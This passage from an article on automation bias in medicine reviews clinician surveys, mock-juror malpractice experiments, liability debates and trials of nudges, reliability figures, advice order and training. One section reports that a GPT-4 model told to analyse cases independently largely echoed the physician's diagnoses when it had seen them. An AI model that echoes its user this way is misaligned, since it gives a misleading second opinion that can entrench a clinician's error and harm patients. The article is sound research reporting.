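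All the answers came from one questionnaire, so nurses who liked the tool may have rated it well on everything. Intending to use a tool is also different from relying on it, since a nurse who accepts every recommendation and one who checks them all could both tick "strongly agree". The result on psychological safety is still relevant to automation bias, because a nurse who expects blame for overriding the tool has a reason to accept a level she doubts. Counting overrides in departments with high and low psychological safety would test this.

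Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, interviewed 18 nurses at two Shanghai hospitals, ten of whom had used an AI triage tool. One welcomed the time such tools save in making decisions, which is the appeal described by the saved-effort theory. Another said that nurses could not use AI with confidence until they knew its "judgment logic". A third felt sure that all these systems follow guidelines and scales, and so give the same result whoever uses them. This would be only partly true of the tool in Jiang's survey, which combines a standard triage scale with machine learning. Nurses can therefore trust a tool because they wrongly think they understand it.

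### The final say

Cooper's team interviewed 20 GPs, geriatricians, nurses and pharmacists in the English West Midlands. The team asked most of them to choose an antidepressant for Janet, an imaginary patient with several long-term illnesses, and then to imagine choosing with the help of an AI tool. Eighteen of the 20 had little or no experience of AI in health care.

One GP insisted that "the clinician has to have the final decision" and never wanted to become "a servant of an AI". Another GP would not double-check the tool, because he assumed it had passed the approval process and thought that checking would defeat its purpose. A trainee would check it, partly from distrust and partly from fear that her own knowledge would go stale.

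The first two positions are compatible, because the first GP was talking about who has authority over the decision and the second about how he would use that authority. A doctor can have the final say on every prescription and still accept every recommendation. Sixteen of the 20 wanted an experienced clinician to oversee the tool's advice, but a clinician who never changed anything would still formally meet that demand.

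The second GP's view also has some merit. If checking takes as long as deciding alone, a tool that needs checking every time saves no time. The difficulty is choosing when to check. Cooper and colleagues report that 11 of the 20 would be comfortable trusting advice that matched their usual practice, while others would be wary, especially of unfamiliar suggestions. Checking only surprising advice is efficient, and agreement between two independent judgements is some evidence that both are right. But this approach offers no protection when the clinician and the tool make the same mistake, as the Spanish family physicians and their assistant often did.

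### Stated caution and measured behaviour

These statements make clinicians sound more careful than they have usually proved to be in experiments. But the people interviewed in Birmingham and Atlanta were not the ones tested in those experiments, and they might have accepted fewer of the planted errors. Studies that measured opinions and behaviour in the same clinicians are more informative. In Vinas's experiment, physicians' attitudes to AI did not predict how closely they followed the advice, and in Nagendran's, intensive-care doctors' ratings of the explanations did not predict it either. Participants in Choudhury's pilot accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though they trusted them less than the correct ones.

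Clinicians' opinions about the case at hand may predict their behaviour better than their opinions about AI. In Rosbach's experiment, pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI. A hospital that wants to know who is likely to defer to AI might therefore do better to ask staff how sure they are about a particular patient.

Clinicians' stated views of AI are a poor measure of whether they will use it or resist its advice. In the Emory survey, 63% agreed that AI makes care more efficient, but emergency staff elsewhere have ignored correct alerts or gradually stopped opening a tool. A direct test would be to ask clinicians to predict how often they would give up a right answer for a wrong one, and then count how often they do.

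### Mock jurors and the radiologist who disagreed

Clinicians may also follow a tool because they fear the consequences of overruling it. Three of Cooper's 20 interviewees worried about their legal position if they did not follow an AI recommendation. Two others thought a tool could help them by documenting the reasons for a decision.

In November 2026 the news site Axios reported that doctors who disagree with AI might be more likely to lose a malpractice suit (Bettelheim, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*). The study behind the story appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 members of the public accounts of imaginary lawsuits in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest, which Axios identifies as lung cancer (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists,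 study finds*, 2025). The researchers randomly varied whether the account mentioned AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate. The results for four versions of the brain case follow.

| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often it does so | About 33% |
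| The AI found the bleed | 73% |

When the AI had found the lung cancer, 79% sided with the patient.

The share of people who blamed the radiologist was about 17 percentage points higher when a correct AI had contradicted the radiologist than when there was no AI, and about six points lower when the AI had made the same mistake. Each version had at most about 270 people, so the six-point difference could easily be due to chance, but the 17-point difference probably is not.

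If the software flags a scan that looks normal to a radiologist, dismissing the flag is legally risky, while ordering another test seldom leads to a lawsuit. Bernstein told Axios that he feared more "defensive medicine", meaning tests that doctors order to protect themselves. If the software flags nothing, the legal incentive to agree with it is much weaker, because half the participants still blamed a radiologist who missed the bleed when the AI had missed it too. Fear of being sued should therefore encourage doctors to act on false alarms more than it encourages them to trust the software when it flags nothing.

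Learning the error rate made participants more lenient. Bernstein attributes this to the error rate correcting their belief that AI gets everything right. In the version where both missed the bleed, participants who learned that the AI rarely misses one may instead have concluded that this bleed was exceptionally hard to see.

The same team then tested with 282 participants whether the radiologist's way of working affects blame (*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*). The AI had flagged the brain scan, and the radiologist had again found nothing. 75% of participants blamed a radiologist who reviewed the scan once, and 53% blamed one who reviewed it twice (Radiology Business, *Medical malpractice and AI*).

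In this imaginary case, the second look protected the radiologist but didn't help the patient, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times. In a real department, a second look might catch some bleeds, but it would also use time the software was supposed to save. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second look would reduce blame when the AI fails to flag the abnormality.

### The risk of following wrong advice

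Agreeing with the software also carries legal risk. Medical Protection, which defends doctors against negligence claims, says in *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) that a doctor may face a claim for rejecting good advice or for following bad advice. It gives two invented examples, both of which lead to a claim. In the first, a commission error, a GP follows software that wrongly recommends a higher dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, and the patient bleeds. In the second, an omission error, a radiologist misses a lung cancer on a chest X-ray, reassured because the software has marked nothing.

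Medical Protection fears that doctors will become a "liability sink", absorbing blame for faults in products they did not design. It argues that British product liability law, which dates from 1987, mainly covers physical goods and gives patients little recourse against software makers. It wants the UK to impose strict liability on AI products, so that patients would not have to prove that the developer was careless. A new EU directive, which member states must adopt by December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. Medical Protection has a financial interest in strict liability, because its own costs should fall if developers pay more.

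The American Medical Association wants legislation that would shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients and require AI companies to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Disclosure may help patients more than the liability shield, since clinicians need this information to decide when to trust a tool. Bernstein's results suggest that it could also help clinicians in court.

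### Mock jurors and real courts

Mock jurors read a short account alone, while real jurors hear witnesses and lawyers and argue with each other. The percentages are also shares of individuals, not of verdicts. If 56% of a population would side with the patient, a random group of 12 would include at least seven such people about 56% of the time. If the share were 73%, it would do so about 92% of the time. Discussion could therefore widen the gap that Bernstein measured, or expert evidence about how hard the bleed was to see could close it. Many claims also settle before a jury hears them.

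The results bear even less directly on England, where a judge decides negligence claims without a jury. The judge asks whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted in the same way, and whether their view has a logical basis. This test could eventually favour doctors who agree with software. Once most radiologists order another scan whenever the software flags the first, a radiologist who doesn't will find fewer colleagues to defend that choice.

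For now this is conjecture. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, said in guidance updated in September 2026 that case law had not yet clarified the standard of care for clinicians using AI. It advises clinicians to always check an AI result before making a clinical decision. It expects patients to sue the treating NHS organisation far more often than the developer. The issues in a claim might include whether the clinician relied on the AI appropriately or failed to apply their own judgement, whether staff used the AI in line with guidance, training and regulatory approval, and whether anyone disregarded its known limitations. NHS Resolution's schemes cover negligence claims even when staff have used AI in unapproved ways, so an NHS doctor has less to fear financially than the mock-jury results might suggest.

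Medical Protection warns that claims take a long time to arise, so the lack of court judgments clarifying the law does not show that clinicians are safe. There are also few American precedents. Michelle Mello, a law professor at Stanford, told The Guardian in *AI could make it harder to establish blame for medical failings* (2025) that courts are well equipped to resolve these issues but will take time and be inconsistent at first.

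None of these studies measured whether fear of a lawsuit changes what clinicians do. An experiment could give radiologists the same scans and software, but tell half of them that the patient's record will permanently show every flag they dismiss. If that half ordered more follow-up tests on healthy patients without finding more disease, the legal risk would be overriding their judgement, even if they had little trust in the software.

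## Trials of ways to reduce automation bias

Hospitals can try to reduce automation bias by changing how and when a tool gives advice, training staff to use it, and checking how they respond. These changes work only if clinicians reject more wrong advice while still accepting correct advice. Making clinicians more suspicious of advice in general would lead them to reject more of the correct advice too.

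The earlier illustration of a model with a 5% error rate shows how easily a remedy could backfire. In 1,000 cases, a physician with 65% adoption and 65% resistance gave up 12 right answers because of wrong advice. A stern warning that raised resistance to 85% would prevent seven of these errors. But it could also make the physician less likely to adopt correct advice in the 285 cases where the model was right and the physician was initially wrong. If every error matters equally, the warning would do more harm than good if it reduced adoption by more than about 2.5 percentage points.

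### What researchers have tested

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies published up to May 2025, each with at least 30 clinicians. The table shows how many studies examined each factor.

| Factor | Studies |
|---|---|
| Clinician's expertise | 34 |
| Explanations of the AI's output | 19 |
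| Whether the advice was right | 13 |
| Clinician's attitude to AI beforehand | 11 |
| The AI's stated certainty | 2 |
| Wording of the advice | 2 |
| Advice before or after the clinician's own judgement | 1 |
| Feedback to clinicians on their performance | 0 |

Of the four factors that researchers studied most, only explanations concern how the tool presents its advice. Of the thirteen studies that measured whether explanations changed clinicians' performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline.

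The wording of an AI's output is relatively easy to change. In one study, clinicians agreed more often with output phrased as instructions than with output that neutrally described the AI's findings. Neutral wording might therefore reduce automation bias, but if clinicians agree less overall, they could also be rejecting more good advice.

### Traffic lights beside the advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a nudge, a change in presentation that steers people without restricting their choices. It came from the Lahore group that had earlier planted errors in ChatGPT's advice. In the study, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations.

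One group saw the recommendations alone. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, followed by an accuracy rating and a coloured light for the recommendation in front of them. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. According to the trial's registration, which the website Syfrah (2026) reproduces, the light was red if the rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at least that high but below 100%, and green at 100%. This was meant to direct physicians' attention to the doubtful answers, so that they did not have to check every answer equally.

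Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is an average over all six cases, so it does not separate the nudge's effect when the advice was wrong from its effect when the advice was correct. The nudge could have raised scores by about 15 points where the advice was wrong and made no difference where it was correct. It could also have raised scores by about 20 points where the advice was wrong but lowered them by about five where it was correct, by making physicians doubt good advice.

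The distinction matters because half the advice in the trial was wrong. If the model were wrong in 5% of cases, the first pattern would raise the average score by less than one point, and the second would lower it by almost four. The result is good evidence that a nudge can help physicians when errors are common, but it does not establish that hospitals should add one to a tool that seldom fails.

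Using errors planted by people may also have made the lights look more reliable than they would be in a clinic, where the mistakes would be ChatGPT's own. Those may be harder for the three rating models to catch, since other language models could make the same mistakes. If the rating models missed one, a physician would see a wrong answer with a green light.

The nudge trial did not include physicians who received error-free advice, so it could not measure how much of the harm from errors the nudge undid. Comparison with the research group's earlier trial, in which errors lowered scores by 14 points, might suggest about half, but that trial used different physicians and a different version of ChatGPT.

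### Telling users when the tool is reliable

The nudge combined an overall accuracy figure with a rating for each case, and the trial could not show which of them helped. Another experiment tested similar information separately. Based on its results, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Beyond Confidence Scores* that clinical tools show how accurate they were on past cases resembling the current one. However, the 272 participants were American adults recruited online, not recruited as clinicians. They judged from details such as age, education and type of work whether a Californian earned more than $80,000 a year (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Predictions*).

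Each participant judged 40 people and learned after each one whether the answer was right. Four of the five groups had help from an AI that was right 32 times out of 40. The researchers chose its eight errors so that half came with a low reliability figure and half with a misleadingly high one. The last three columns of the table give the odds that participants followed the AI, relative to the odds for those who saw only its prediction.

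| What participants saw | Correct answers | AI right | AI wrong, low figure | AI wrong, high figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | | | |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

The overall accuracy figure seems to have made people follow the AI slightly more whether it was right or wrong, which would explain why the figure barely improved their answers. Figures for each case led people to follow more of the correct predictions and fewer of the wrong ones that came with a low figure. On average, both groups given these case-by-case figures scored slightly above the 80% they would have got by always following the AI.

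But both groups were also more likely than people shown only a prediction to follow the AI when it was confidently wrong. The increase was smaller with accuracy on similar cases than with confidence scores, but the difference was not statistically significant. Gurney and colleagues describe accuracy on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI is confidently wrong, which the original results do not support. Plain confidence scores also produced slightly better results overall, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer showing accuracy on similar cases.

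A reliability figure, like stated confidence, helps only people who can do better than the tool when the figure is low. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which unaided people answered 24.6% of one set of problems correctly. With AI predictions, they answered between 53.5% and 60.5% correctly, and adding probabilities, heat maps or explanations made no detectable difference. The people who judged incomes, who were right 78% of the time without help, could make better use of a warning.

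The way a probability is presented may also affect how people rely on AI. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), people judged whether skin images showed cancer. Their accuracy rose from 53% to 67% with AI, but was still lower than the AI's own. Showing them a well-calibrated probability was not enough to correct their reliance on the AI. They adjusted it better when the same information appeared as a frequency, such as "8 out of 10".

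Information about a tool's weaknesses can also make people use it more. Cabrera et al. (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, told participants how an AI behaved on particular kinds of case. Accuracy improved in two of three tasks, but often mainly because people relied more on the AI where it was accurate, rather than because they corrected its failures. For clinicians with a strong model, this added reliance could be more valuable than correcting failures.

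Clinicians may pay little attention to accuracy figures, however. Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, asked 275 Spanish health professionals to rate their trust in AI in 16 imaginary scenarios. A familiar interface affected trust about seven times as much as stated accuracy did (coefficients of 0.71 and 0.10), and agreement within the team affected it almost as much as the interface (0.64). Trust ratings have predicted behaviour poorly in other experiments, but this result is a reason to test whether clinicians use such figures before counting them as a safeguard.

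### Asking for the clinician's opinion first

Asking clinicians to answer before they see the tool's advice should make them defer to it less, but it may also anchor them to their own answer. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) attributes under-reliance on AI second opinions to this anchoring.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders using the customised GPT-4 described earlier. Twenty-seven physicians saw the model's analysis of each case before giving their own. Another 43 answered first, then pasted the case and their answer into the model. In both groups, the model could produce a synthesis that listed where its analysis and the physician's agreed or differed and included criticisms of each diagnosis.

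Physicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first, 82% when they answered first, and 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone averaged 87%. The 90% reported earlier for the AI alone is a rounded median, so it is less comparable with the physicians' means. Physicians who answered first closed 58% of the gap between conventional resources and the AI alone, and those who saw its analysis first closed 83%. The three-point difference between these two groups could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (1.1 to 16).

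This does not mean that seeing the advice first protects physicians from automation bias. The model scored well above the unaided physicians, so anything that made physicians follow it more would tend to raise their scores. The trial included no planted errors, and its reported results do not separate out the cases where the model was wrong. The physicians who answered first showed some sign of harm. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 of 146 cases after they saw the AI's analysis, but rose in 52.

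The physicians' answers also influenced the model, even though Everett and colleagues had told it to analyse each case independently before considering what the physician had written. They checked 29 cases from each group. When the model had the physician's answer, its supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases. The figure was 3% when the model had not seen any physician's answer and its list was compared with that of a physician working on the same case.

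A physician who had the wrong diagnosis could therefore receive what looked like a second opinion supporting it. Developers could avoid this by having the model analyse the case before it receives the physician's answer. Until someone repeats the comparison that way, it will be unclear how well a truly independent second opinion would work. The trial also cannot show whether the synthesis helped, because both groups had access to one, and the model failed to display it in 10% of the cases where physicians answered first.

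A larger experiment, described in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, found a clearer effect of order on deference. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI. Physicians were generally resilient when the AI was wrong, but they deferred to it more if they saw its suggestion before making their own judgement, especially when the suggestion came with an explanation written by a language model.

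The two studies are compatible because advice seems to influence clinicians more when it comes first, which helps when the tool is better than the clinician and harms when it is worse. The only study of order in Jackson's review also found better performance when the AI's recommendation came first. To find out whether asking for the clinician's opinion first improves judgement or only reduces deference, researchers would need to compare the two orders separately on cases where the tool is right and where it is wrong.

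### Training

Training on the limits of AI should help clinicians recognise when to check its advice, but the Lahore group's two experiments with planted errors cannot measure the effect of training because they included only trained physicians. The nudge trial required at least ten hours of training.

A trial that includes only trained physicians can't show whether training reduces the harm from wrong advice. Suppose trained physicians score 14 points lower when their advice contains errors. If untrained physicians would score 20 points lower, training prevents six points of harm, but if they would score only ten points lower, training makes the harm worse, perhaps by giving physicians too much confidence in the tool. Such a trial also can't show whether training changes how often physicians consult a tool. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% consulted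 ChatGPT in the first experiment, which had no untrained group for comparison.

Cusacovich and colleagues note that language models seem to bring larger benefits when physicians have had AI training. The Lahore group's trained physicians gained far more from GPT-4o than the untrained physicians in Goh's diagnostic trial gained from GPT-4. But the Lahore physicians also started from a much lower score and used a different model, so training is one of several possible explanations.

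Skitka's flight-simulator study did include untrained students. If its result held for clinicians, training would reduce commission errors but leave omission errors untouched.

The studies of clinicians in Jackson's review are less encouraging. In one, an educational intervention did not change clinicians' trust in AI. In two others, knowing more about AI made no difference to performance or was associated with worse performance. These findings do not settle whether training reduces automation bias, because clinicians' trust can stay the same while they become better at checking the AI's advice.

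Practice with a tool's mistakes might teach more than a lecture. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise for second-year medical students that combines a lecture on AI's abilities and limits with diagnostic work using a chatbot. To measure the benefit of such a course, researchers could randomly assign students to take it either before or after a test that mixes right and wrong advice.

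### Monitoring clinicians after a tool arrives

Hospitals could monitor the override rate, which is the share of a tool's recommendations that clinicians reject. A rate near zero may suggest that nobody is checking the recommendations, but demanding more overrides could easily lead to more mistakes. In the illustration with a 5% error rate, the physician would override the model in roughly 120 of 1,000 cases, excluding those where both were wrong, and the model would be right in about 100 of those 120.

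Override rates are more useful if an independent expert also reviews a sample of the cases. The sample needs to include recommendations that clinicians accepted, because reviewing only the overrides would miss wrong advice that clinicians followed.

Periodic tests without the tool could reveal a loss of unassisted skill, but results from ordinary patients would vary too much to judge one person. An endoscopist with a true adenoma detection rate of 28% could easily record anything from 19% to 37% in 100 unassisted colonoscopies, enough variation to hide a fall as large as the one in Poland. A department could pool its results or test everyone on the same set of past images with known answers. Using the same images removes differences between patients, but clinicians who know they are being tested may search more carefully than usual.

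There is little evidence on whether either kind of monitoring reduces automation bias. None of the 45 studies in Jackson's review gave clinicians feedback on their performance, and only one followed their decisions over time, for two weeks. Jackson and colleagues recommend research on both. The Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies show that hospitals can measure unassisted performance, but did not test whether giving endoscopists their results would help them maintain that performance.
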